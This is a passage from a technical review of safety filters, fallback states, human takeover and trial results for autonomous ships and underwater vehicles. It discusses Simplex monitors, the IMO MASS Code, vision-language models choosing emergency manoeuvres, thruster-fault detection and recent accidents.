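The guarantee has another gap because Vaaler and colleagues let the program break the distance limits, at a high penalty, so that it always returns a command. Kim argues that a limit the program can trade against other goals does not guarantee safety. But with strict limits, the program would have found no command that met them when the other ship turned, and the vessel would have needed a separate backup. Returning the least bad command is sensible, as long as the assurance case does not present it as proof of safety.

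Training with a filter can also make the main controller worse. Vaaler and colleagues trained several networks with the filter on and tested them with it off. A network that received no penalty for collision risk or for triggering the filter avoided collisions in only 23% of the tests, compared with 94% for a network penalized for triggering the filter and 99% for one penalized for collision risk. Without such penalties, the network learns little about avoiding obstacles, so the vehicle has one layer of protection instead of two.

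### Wrong models and shared faults

All these methods rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. If weed on the propeller reduces the example vessel's deceleration from 0.1 to 0.08 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 125 to 156 metres, an increase about three times as large as that from a two-second delay. Even with a clean propeller, a following current of 0.5 metres per second carries the vessel 25 metres farther while it stops, and continues to carry it afterwards.

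Vaaler and colleagues estimate such forces from the difference between predicted and actual motion. They assume that the forces change slowly, which is truer of a tidal current than of a gust of wind or the wake of a passing ship.

Engineers can also give the model a range of values instead of a single one. The reachable set then covers more possibilities, but it grows, and the backup takes over more often. Musau and colleagues measured how much of the time the image-based network still drove their simulated car:

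| Uncertainty in the car's parameters | Exact position known | Position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

In the last column, the typical reachable set was about 240 times as large at 45% as at 0%. At 45%, the backup controller is effectively driving the car, and better measurements of the car would help more than a better main controller.

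Common-cause failures can also defeat Simplex. If a lidar fails to detect a kayak, the decision module finds no overlap and lets the dangerous command through. A backup that uses the same lidar would not avoid the kayak either. A jammed fin limits both controllers, so designers have to test the backup on a damaged vehicle as well as an undamaged one.

If another car suddenly swerves across the track, every possible path may end in a crash, whichever controller is used. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state. A longer horizon makes such states less likely, but ruling them out would require correctly predicting the other car's movements for an unlimited time.

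### Switching back and finishing the mission

After the backup slows the vessel, the stopping distance is shorter, so the main controller's next command may pass the check. If the decision module switches back immediately, the main controller accelerates and the backup soon has to take over again. Musau and colleagues prevent this by requiring 30 safe checks in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds. A vessel that needs 50 seconds to stop would probably need a longer wait, or a larger clearance for switching back to the main controller than for switching to the backup. Either measure keeps the less capable controller in use for longer.

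A filter can prevent a vessel from completing its mission even though it doesn't switch controllers. In the area with hundreds of small islands, some of Vaaler and colleagues' runs ended without the vessel colliding or reaching its destination, because the safety margins closed off the passages ahead and the network had rarely needed to turn back during training. Trende and Ögren's filter keeps the boat out of any channel too narrow for a U-turn. This is reasonable for a boat that cannot brake and has information only about its immediate surroundings, but it could make some harbours inaccessible.

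*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the car can complete its mission as well as whether it is driving safely. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would come too close to other traffic, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel before the goal. In simulator tests with deliberate errors in the route commands, with 108 runs per method, the share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety stayed at 44% and detected none of the mission errors, since it had no information about checkpoints or fuel.

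When the monitor predicted only one or two steps ahead, it intervened about 15 times per run and just over half the missions succeeded. When it predicted four steps ahead, it intervened about five times per run and 72% of missions succeeded. In separate runs without errors, the four-step version wrongly rejected 8% of the feasible commands.

The backup limited what the monitor could achieve. In all 30 runs that still failed, the backup had taken over, usually in dense traffic, but keeping to the lane and slowing down did not prevent the failure. The monitor predicts the outcome of the planner's command but not of the backup's, so it can reject a route that would use too much fuel and replace it with a slow manoeuvre that also makes the goal unreachable. An underwater vehicle with a low battery could have the same problem if its backup turns away from an obstacle and leaves too little energy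 to return home.

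## Fallback states at sea and the handover to a human operator

A backup controller deals with the next few seconds or minutes. If the problem lasts longer, as with fog or a failed radio link, the vessel needs a fallback state in which it can wait until conditions improve or a person takes over. The right state depends on the depth, the current, the traffic and what has failed.

### When each fallback makes matters worse

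| Fallback | What it needs | A case where it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the engines | Open water in the direction of drift | The wind pushes the ship onto rocks |
| Holding position | Thrusters, power and a reliable position | The satellite position is false, so the thrusters push the ship towards a quay |
| Anchoring | Suitable depth and seabed | The anchor catches a power cable, or the ship blocks a shipping lane |
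| Continuing slowly | Enough speed to steer, and sensors that cover the stopping distance | A crosswind overpowers the rudder in a narrow channel |
| Returning | Enough energy, and working navigation | The route home leads back through the storm that caused the problem |
| Surfacing (underwater vehicles) | Clear water above | The vehicle comes up under a passing ship |

A fallback state also has to keep the ship safe until an operator can take over. Suppose a ship's navigation computer fails 500 metres upwind of a reef, and the ship stops its engines and drifts at 0.5 metres per second. It will reach the reef in about 17 minutes. If an operator can take remote control within two minutes, stopping is a good choice. If the radio link has failed too, stopping only delays the accident, and the ship should anchor.

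What is happening around a ship can matter as much as the positions of nearby objects. A ship should move away from a burning boat, but turning its propellers next to a diver endangers the diver, even if they only hold the ship in place.

### The MASS Code's rules

The IMO's MASS Code allows a ship to have several fallback states. For each one, the designers should define in advance the conditions for entering it, the actions the ship takes, and the procedure for recovering. All three should be testable, so a plan that merely leaves the decision to the operator would not qualify. The designers should also assess the risk of each state and show that the state keeps the situation from getting worse.

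If the risk is high enough, a ship in normal operation should always have at least two independent fallback states. The harbour ferry could hold position or return to its quay, but these two states are not independent, because both need thrusters and a position estimate, so one failure could rule out both. An anchor that drops under its own weight needs neither. However, the ferry cannot safely anchor where a cable crosses the harbour bed, so the designers would have to move the route or find another fallback.

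The navigation system should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, and a master ashore cannot give that approval when the link is broken. For the vessel to return in that case, the approved plan must already include the return route.

The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. It should also raise an alert if it needs a fallback state but cannot enter one.

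A ship that loses its connection to shore does not always need to enter a fallback state. The Code calls for monitoring the link's performance and for measures against disconnection, including a fallback state "when necessary". A ship on the open sea might safely continue through a ten-second interruption that would be dangerous in a harbour. The rule is stricter if communication is lost after a security incident. The ship should then be able to stay in its fallback state until secure communication and control return. Because the Code sets no time limit, this is demanding for an electric ferry that uses its battery to hold position.

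An intruder in the remote operations centre is a different danger, because they could use the operator's own controls. The Code therefore calls for a separate way to cut off a compromised centre. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from elsewhere, possibly on board.

Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise its decisions and intervene. They should always be ready to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The override should be simple to use, give control immediately, and be independent of the systems it controls. A stop button whose signal passed through the planner would not be independent, because it would fail if the planner crashed. Only one location should have control at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore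 should show which one.

Under these rules, an override can respond at once while the operator is still working out what has happened, and the Code does not define "ample time" in seconds.

### Programming the priorities

Several conditions for a fallback can arise together, so the software needs an order of priority. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, describe the behaviour tree of a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters. The tree contains a branching point called a selector, which considers its branches in a fixed order and runs only the first one that applies. The fallbacks come in this order:

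| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery at or below its lower limit | Surface |
| 2 | Sensor failure | Surface |
| 3 | Obstacle closer than the mission's limit | Abandon the mission and surface, avoiding obstacles |
| 4 | Battery only just sufficient to get home | Return home, if this function is switched on |
| 5 | Geofence reached, meaning the maximum distance from home | Return home |
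| 6 | Pipe lost for more than 120 seconds | Loiter until the sonar detects it again |

The mission continues only if none of these conditions holds. Other parts of the tree run at the same time as the selector. One copies sensor readings into shared memory and compares them with the limits, and another steers around obstacles whatever the vehicle is doing.

Suppose the vehicle loses the pipe and begins to loiter. When the battery has only just enough charge for the trip home, the fourth condition overrides the sixth and the vehicle turns back. If a strong sea current then drains the battery to its lower limit, the first condition takes over and the vehicle surfaces.

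If the designers had ranked the response to a lost pipe above the return home, the vehicle would have loitered until the battery reached its lower limit and then surfaced far from home, even though every action worked as programmed. A tool such as BehaVerify can prove that the software follows the chosen order, but engineers still have to decide whether that order is sensible.

Setting the limits takes similar judgement. Stojcsics and colleagues chose a limit of 120 seconds so that a buried stretch of pipe would not interrupt the mission. But at 1 metre per second, a vehicle that has really lost the pipe could travel 120 metres before it begins to loiter.

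The vehicle can also respond in stages. When a monitor detects that the sonar images increasingly differ from the training data, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If the difference keeps growing, the tree stops using the network's estimates of the pipe's position. The vehicle resumes full speed when the images return to normal.

Vanderbilt University's project page *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes an emergency brake as one of the fallbacks. A program on the vehicle computes a reachable set for the commanded heading. If the set includes a collision or a forbidden zone, the vehicle stops and then rises straight to the surface.

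Most of these fallbacks end with the vehicle at the surface, which is reasonable in open water. Under a pier or a busy shipping lane, surfacing could cause a collision, and a forward-looking sonar gives little warning of a hull directly above. The designers could add a higher-priority condition that delays surfacing while a ship is overhead, but the vehicle would need an upward-facing sensor and enough battery to wait.

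### How long people need to take over

Few takeover times have been measured for ships so far. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence. The first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports survey estimates for merchant ships. Taking over and regaining an understanding of the situation could take minutes, including the walk to the controls. Respondents' estimates of the time available in a hazardous situation were also several minutes, but varied widely.

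The harbour ferry's cameras detect an approaching kayak only 22 metres beyond the ferry's stopping distance, and the two craft close that gap in about five seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds therefore cannot replace automatic braking, but can help once the ferry has stopped.

In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected takeover outcomes, and the lack of a decision support system compounded the effect. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration of one operator acceptably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions.

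Sharing operators between ships depends on the ships rarely needing help at the same time, but fog or a failed mobile-phone mast can affect many of them at once. Suppose one operator supervises ten ferries that all enter a fog bank at the same time, and needs two minutes to assess each ferry and move it to safety. The last ferry waits 18 minutes for help. Under the Code, a station that handles several ships should be able to group alerts by ship and pass some of them to another station, which helps only if someone there is free.

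Even an operator who supervises only one ship may be slow to take over. Wróbel and colleagues note the widely accepted view that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift. An operator who has watched an uneventful crossing for three hours may need longer to react than one who has just handled an alert.

Operators may also face problems that nobody has prepared them for. In *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) argue that if an autonomous ship cannot even bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its consequences. The controls and displays might then hinder the operator, because their designers did not foresee the situation either.

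This argument goes too far, because designers can foresee that a fallback will sometimes fail and accept the remaining risk. The Code's alert for a ship that cannot enter a fallback state is one example. But the argument does apply to new hazards. After interviewing operators from two Swedish transport agencies, who thought aloud about simulated emergencies, Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend that engineering firms integrate development more closely with operations. They also recommend that researchers make scripted test scenarios more flexible and less focused on realism.

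### Choosing a manoeuvre before the operator is ready

Christensen and colleagues developed Semantic Lookout to keep a vessel safe between the alert and the takeover. Conventional collision avoidance uses the positions and movements of objects, so it might treat a buoy with a diver's flag as a small obstacle that the vessel can pass closely, even though the flag means people may be underwater. Semantic Lookout uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text.

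Running such a model on every image would be slow and expensive, so a faster monitor first looks for unusual scenes. One model describes the camera image in a sentence, and another turns the sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The anomaly score is

*s* = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any ordinary scene)

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The monitor compares each image with 1,000 ordinary scenes and raises an alert if *s* exceeds 0.2375, a threshold that 95% of the ordinary scenes stay below.

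In a small test, the monitor detected all ten artificial anomalies, such as a burning dock and floating containers, and raised false alerts for about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten anomalies tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The false alerts are a more immediate problem, because the monitor processes one image every one or two seconds. At 4%, it would raise a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average, though the false alerts would probably come in clusters.

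After an alert, the system takes these steps:

1. A segmentation network marks every pixel in the camera image as water or not water.
2. A program draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of something else.
3. It keeps up to 15 well-separated paths and draws them on the image with numbers. Number 0 means holding position.
4. The vision-language model receives this image and returns one number, with a few words on what it sees, why it matters and what the vessel should do.
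5. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, or holds position, until the operator takes over or the alert ends.

The model cannot invent a manoeuvre or change the voyage plan. If its output arrives too late or in the wrong format, or if no safe path remains, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator. This design limits the damage from a wrong answer, but a path across open water can still lead towards a diver.

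The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software combines the autopilot's command *τ*ₘ with the operator's command *τ*ₕ:

*τ* = (1 − *α*)*τ*ₘ + (0.5 + 0.5*α*)*τ*ₕ

When the operator moves the joystick, *α* rises gradually from 0 to 1. Christensen and colleagues describe this as giving the operator at least 50% authority from the start. If the autopilot commands thrust ahead and the operator commands equal thrust astern, however, the operator's command at first only halves the thrust ahead. The two commands cancel out when *α* reaches one third, and the vessel receives thrust astern only after that. This delay may be harmless at 1 knot, but on a faster ship it would be hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for immediate control.

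### How well the models understood the scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested the models on 40 harbour scenes photographed from milliAmpere1, a 5-metre research vessel in Norway. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but the fires and signs had been added to real photographs with an image-editing model.

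The language model GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with descriptions written by people. Recognizing the hazard counted for half the score, and the rest was divided equally between its implications and the proposed action. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. These models were current in 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

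The models were much better at recognizing large, obvious hazards. Among answers about diver's flags, 64% scored in the lowest quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. The models often mistook flags and distant swimmers for buoys or clutter. Only the sign and fire groups were edited, so the editing may explain some of the difference. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the size and rarity of the hazard more important.

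A model that had missed the hazard sometimes still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear. An operator who reads this advice might assume that the system has understood the scene, take over, and steer around the visible boats into the divers.

### Comparison with people and simple rules

At least 11 people rated the numbered options for each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it, and each scene could have up to three "best" options. Each model answered three times, and the system used the majority answer, or held position if there was no majority.

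| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Typical time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 7 s |
| GPT-4o | 22 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 6 s |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |

The best model did better than every fixed rule, but in 13 of the 40 scenes it made a choice that the raters did not accept. Its advantage is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its rate of acceptable choices (52% to 80%) overlaps the interval for always going to starboard (35% to 65%). Christensen and colleagues also picked this model as the best of 21 combinations of model and setting on the same scenes, which tends to exaggerate its lead.

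The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing paths. A model can correctly write that the vessel should keep away from a flag and then choose a line that passes too close to it. The raters had the same limited view as the models, so their choices are evidence of what seems reasonable in a single photograph, not of what would have been safest.

The fire scenes allowed a more direct test because moving away from a fire is clearly right. Christensen and colleagues marked each fire's position and simulated the chosen movement for up to a minute. Positive numbers mean the vessel moved away.

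| Method | Average change after 10 s | After 60 s | Range after 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout, GPT-5 low | −0.3 m | +3.5 m | −0.9 to +19.5 m |
| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Keep to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −6.7 to +3.5 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −6.6 to −2.3 m |

Semantic Lookout did best on average, but more than half of its total gain over the ten scenes came from one scene. In the other nine, the vessel moved away by an average of only about 1.7 metres. All the paths lead forward from the bow, so a vessel facing a fire cannot back away, which is what a human helmsman might do first. The simulation also did not include the model's response time.

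### The trial on the water

The team then ran the whole sequence five times on milliAmpere1, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. They raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test the fast monitor. GPT-5 at its medium setting took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, it recognized the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. A participant ashore then took over with the joystick and steered to the dock.

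All five participants took over safely, although three had never driven a boat before the study and none had driven one remotely. They first practised driving the vessel without an anomaly. During the test they waited beside the controls, and the team brought them over only after the model had decided and the vessel had begun to move. The trial therefore did not measure how fast an operator could respond to an alert.

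The participants had trouble dividing their attention between the camera image, the map and the text. Several overlooked the marker on the map showing when and where the system had detected the anomaly. They found the model's explanation too long to read during the handover and asked for short labels and the planned path to be shown in the camera view.

Whether 30 seconds is fast enough depends on how soon an operator can take over and how fast the ship is moving. The model's answer comes too late to help if the operator can take over after 20 seconds, but even a slow model could protect the vessel for most of a takeover that lasts several minutes. Christensen and colleagues assumed that the vessel starts from rest, whereas a ship moving at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres in 30 seconds and could pass the start of every path before the model had chosen one. They recommend a model that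 produces an answer in under ten seconds and repeats its assessment, with a slower model providing a second assessment when time allows.

The tests covered one harbour and left out night, rain and glare, all of which could affect the camera. The models also ran on remote servers, so a lost internet connection could cut off both the operator and the model, leaving the vessel to hold position. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that can run on board, which would not depend on the connection.

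### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

Another way to deal with a slow model is to run it before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses large models at intervals during normal operation to identify possible fallback goals and anticipate failures. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner computes a route to one of these goals, avoiding areas that are dangerous because of what they contain. Ganai, Sinha and their co-author Marco Pavone also worked on Semantic Lookout.

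FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow models prompted only after the alarm. The comparison used artificial benchmarks and data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. FORTRESS also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a quadrotor drone. It has no maritime results, and a ship's planner would have to account for currents and long stopping distances.

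Ganai and colleagues present FORTRESS as a way to eliminate hard-coded fallbacks and human safety interventions. Under the MASS Code, that would be a disadvantage, because the fallback response should be predefined and testable and a person should be able to intervene. A designer could keep the timing of FORTRESS but restrict its choices to approved manoeuvres. For example, the ferry could update its preferred waiting place every minute from a list the administration has already accepted. The ferry could then respond to an alarm without waiting for a large model, but its choice could be up to a minute old, and a kayak might have entered the waiting place in the meantime.

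## Results from underwater and surface vessel trials

DARPA planned to test several of these safeguards together on one vessel in its Assured Autonomy programme. The autonomous surface ship in Neema's 2017 briefing had to trail an escaping vessel and obey the COLREGs. Over three phases, it would learn to recognize other craft, then choose how to pursue one, and finally predict how both vessels would move. The first two phases would end with simulations, and the third with a physical demonstration on a substitute vessel.

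The briefing also contained numerical targets. Neema offered them as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own.

| Measure | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest system that design tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
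| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000 to 100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

Dimensions are the quantities that describe a system's state, such as speed and heading. Monitoring overhead is the extra computing that the monitors need, relative to what the system normally uses.

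Cutting physical trials to a thousandth of the original number would leave 10 to 100. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%. The target is therefore reasonable only if proofs and simulations supply nearly all the evidence and the physical trials mainly check that the models match the vessel.

In the end, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman worked on the underwater inspection vehicle instead of a surface ship. After the 18-month first phase, DARPA reported that the vehicle could do in one mission what typically takes several, using significantly less time and energy. These are gains in performance rather than safety, and DARPA gave no figures to compare with the targets. Neema said the second phase would cover more hazards, make the vehicle more robust to changes in its surroundings and improve its responses to faults.

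DARPA does not appear to have published overall results for the second and third phases. Papers by individual teams suggest that the targets were ambitious. The proofs about the underwater vehicle's obstacle avoidance used a vehicle model with eight states, well short of the 20 dimensions planned for the first phase. ReSonAte's monitors made each computing cycle on the simulated car about nine times as long. This is far more than a 10% increase, although cycle time is not the same measure as DARPA's overhead.

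### A learned detector for failing thrusters

Stojcsics and colleagues tested some of the underwater vehicle's safeguards in detail. Their study appeared in September 2021, during the period originally scheduled for the third phase. They used a simulated BlueROV2, which has four horizontal thrusters for moving and steering and two vertical ones for controlling depth.

Once a second, a small neural network receives 13 numbers: the command sent to each thruster, each thruster's rotation speed, and the commanded change of heading. It assigns them to one of 22 classes. One class means that all thrusters are healthy, and another that a vertical thruster is weak. The other 20 cover five levels of damage to each horizontal thruster: one severe level, for efficiency below 50%, and four mild levels, for bands between 50% and 90%.

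The vehicle's response depends on the class:

- *Mild damage to a horizontal thruster.* The software weakens the thruster on the opposite side to match. If a thruster drops to 63%, for example, the network should place it in the 60–70% band, and the software then runs its partner at 65%. The vehicle loses some thrust but no longer pulls to one side.
- *Severe damage to a horizontal thruster.* The software switches off the damaged thruster and its partner, because a thruster with a fishing net in it could damage itself further. The vehicle keeps half its horizontal thrust.
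- *Damage to a vertical thruster.* The software raises a warning, and the vehicle surfaces if the warning persists. It does not weaken the other vertical thruster, because the vehicle might then lack the thrust to surface.

A false detection of severe damage would halve a healthy vehicle's thrust. The software therefore changes the thrusters only if a monitor accepts the network's output.

The monitor uses the same conformal method as the image monitors. A second network, trained to place readings from the same class close together, turns the 13 numbers into a point. For each class, the monitor divides the distance from the new point to that class's centre by the distance to the nearest other centre. It compares this ratio with a calibration set to obtain a p-value for the class. An output's credibility is the p-value of the class that the detector chose, and its confidence is 1 minus the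 highest p-value of any other class.

Stojcsics and colleagues used eight test sequences to find the best way to combine the two. The software accepts an output if

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

The minus sign before the confidence is surprising, because it means that higher confidence makes acceptance less likely. If *c* is the credibility and *q* is the highest p-value of any other class, the rule becomes

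0.9*c* + 0.3*q* > 0.2

If *c* is 0 and *q* is 0.8, the monitor strongly favours a different class from the one the detector chose, but the software still accepts the detector's output because 0.24 is greater than 0.2. The rule therefore tests mainly whether the readings resemble any known condition, and only partly whether the detector chose the right one. This conflicts with the reasoning of Stojcsics and colleagues, who regard low credibility combined with low confidence as a sign that another class may be more plausible.

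When the software rejects an output, it treats the vehicle as healthy and makes no change to the thrusters, which avoids needless shutdowns. But if a net catches two thrusters at once, the readings may not resemble any of the 22 classes, and the vehicle would then continue without responding to the fault.

### How many errors the monitor removed

Stojcsics and colleagues collected their training data from 349 simulated runs of five minutes each. They shuffled the individual readings and put 80% into the training set and 20% into the calibration set. Readings taken one second apart could therefore end up in different sets, so the detector's 92.6% accuracy on the calibration set is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new mission. On new missions with sharper turns, its accuracy fell to 84.05%. The table compares ways of filtering its outputs on those missions.

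| Method | Recall | Accuracy | Outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 84.05% | 84.05% | 0% |
| Accept if the detector's own certainty exceeds 0.99 | 21.45% | 33.24% | 81.24% |
| Accept if the credibility exceeds 0.6 | 91.64% | 92.37% | 29.50% |
| Combined rule | 98.37% | 93.85% | 12.54% |

The increase in recall from 84% to 98% is misleading because the two figures measure different things. The combined rule's figures are consistent with each other only if recall means the share of the detector's correct outputs that the rule accepts. By that definition, the detector alone would have a recall of 100%, since nothing rejects its outputs. The combined rule's accuracy counts both the correct outputs it accepts and the wrong ones it rejects.

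By these percentages, the rule accepts about 827 correct outputs and 48 wrong ones out of every 1,000, and rejects 112 wrong ones and 14 correct ones. It still removes about 70% of the detector's errors and loses less than 2% of its correct outputs. About 94.5% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

At one output a second, 48 accepted errors per 1,000 outputs is still about one every 21 seconds. Many of these may only confuse neighbouring levels of damage, such as 58% and 62%, which would barely affect the steering. Mistaking a healthy thruster for a severely damaged one would matter much more, but the overall percentages do not separate the two kinds of error.

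### Missions with damaged thrusters

The main test consisted of 60 missions of five waypoints each, with three missions for each level of damage to each horizontal thruster. Stojcsics and colleagues ran every mission with and without the safeguards and stopped each run after 150 seconds. They ran more than 400 simulations in total, including those for training.

| Vehicle | Missions finished | Average time, finished missions | Average distance from the planned path |
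|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Not applicable | 88.67 s | 1.69 m |
| Damaged, without safeguards | 33 of 60 | 90.55 s | 5.75 m |
| Damaged, with safeguards | 54 of 60 | 88.21 s | 1.99 m |

The difference in time is small because the average leaves out the missions that never finished, so the number of finished missions is a better measure of the benefit. Stojcsics and colleagues give a distance of 1.63 metres with the safeguards, but that figure omits the two kinds of damage for which the vehicle still failed. Both the 1.99 metres in the table and the 5.75 metres without safeguards include them.

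In one mission, the front left thruster dropped to 41% efficiency during a left turn. The detector identified the fault after one second, the software switched off both front thrusters, and the vehicle finished its route. Without these safeguards, the vehicle could not make its last right turn. On average, the software adjusted the thrusters 2.42 seconds after the damage occurred. The slowest response took more than eight seconds, but the damage in that case was very slight and the delay did little harm.

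All six missions that still failed involved severe damage to a rear thruster. The detector identified these faults within about two seconds, so a faster detector would not have helped. The vehicle could not finish in time after the software switched off both rear thrusters. Running both at 41% might have worked better, at the risk of further damage.

The choice of faults also made the task easier. The four mild faults had efficiencies of 56.5%, 66.5%, 76.5% and 86.5%, each only 1.5 percentage points from the middle of its band, so the partner thruster almost exactly matched the damaged one every time. A thruster at 51% would be harder, because the software would run its partner at 55% and the detector could easily misclassify the damage as severe.

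Vanderbilt University later updated the monitor and reports on its project page that the new version eliminates most false alarms. The software can also run on a real BlueROV2, although the page shows the new monitor in simulation.

### Surface trials from ACTUV to 2026

DARPA had tested a surface vessel under the COLREGs in an earlier programme, ACTUV, which aimed to develop an uncrewed ship that could follow submarines. According to Naval Technology, the contractor Leidos put the planned ship's software and sensors on a 32-foot work boat. The test phase lasted 42 days and included 26,000 simulation runs. In 101 scenarios, the system changed the boat's course and speed and kept it 1 kilometre from another vessel. It also complied with the COLREGs in unplanned encounters and steered the boat through narrow channels.

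At best, the 101 scenarios rule out failure rates above about 3% per encounter. The 26,000 simulations could support a much stronger claim, but a run can be completed without being passed. The tests also involved only one other vessel at a time, though Leidos planned to add several vessels and hostile manoeuvres later. The trial used a work boat, which stops sooner than a full-size ship, so it was better evidence for the software's decisions than for its safety distances.

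The full-size ship, Sea Hunter, later made a round trip of more than 4,000 miles to Pearl Harbor. Fortune reports that its navigation and collision avoidance worked as intended. However, a mechanical fault threatened to end the voyage. Fourteen support staff were following in an escort ship, and some of them set out in an inflatable boat to deal with the fault. Without an escort, Sea Hunter would have needed spare machinery or a safe way to wait for help.

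In *Certifying for Operate Safely*, Baker and Balfour mention another large US vessel that sailed 4,421 nautical miles, 98% of it fully autonomously, with six people on board. If the percentage refers to distance, people were in control for about 88 nautical miles. The percentage does not show whether they were doing routine work in harbour or preventing a collision, a difference that matters a great deal.

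Baker and Balfour write from experience with the Royal Navy's APAC24, a standard 24-foot-class boat with autonomous controls. In October 2023, the navy's certification body allowed it to operate by remote control with nobody on board, but only for experiments and within limited areas. The regulators who came to watch the trials had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe, although the experimenters had criteria for success.

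Baker and Balfour suspect that a lack of trust leads regulators to demand more of autonomous vessels than of crewed ones. They also describe a good reason for caution. A certificate for uncrewed systems from Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, confirms basic functions such as starting and stopping on command. It does not cover the boat's stopping distance or the distance at which it can identify an object, which together determine whether it can avoid a kayak.

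Companies and navies announced further progress in 2026. In August, the shipbuilder HII announced that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had recognized the successful completion of its project for a small uncrewed boat (Seapower Magazine, *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy*, 2026). In October, HD Hyundai and Anduril reported a demonstration of their autonomous vessel (The Maritime Executive, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*). The US Navy also deployed a medium-sized uncrewed vessel for the first time, according to Seck (2026) in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*. Completing a project shows that a boat satisfied its customer, but outsiders would need to know the hours at sea, the traffic encountered and how often a person had to intervene to estimate how often such boats fail.

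### Three accidents

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat and a small uncrewed research vessel collided on Lake Erie, and one person had a minor injury. The research vessel belonged to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, and was holding position by returning to set points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Only about a foot of the research vessel's hull was visible above the water, recreational boats were unlikely to detect it by radar, and it had no way to sound a warning. It could not assess traffic or avoid a collision by itself, and the pilot ashore monitored it only passively.

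The vessel had effectively no look-out. Many autonomous vessels hold position as a fallback, and this accident shows that they still need to detect approaching traffic and make themselves visible while they wait. The Board recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. It also asked the Coast Guard for national standards on visibility and collision avoidance.

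The second accident occurred on 23 June 2025 in Channel Islands Harbor, California, where support boats were towing the US Navy's uncrewed boats out to sea for a test. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and was rescued. A Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the uncrewed boat's engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

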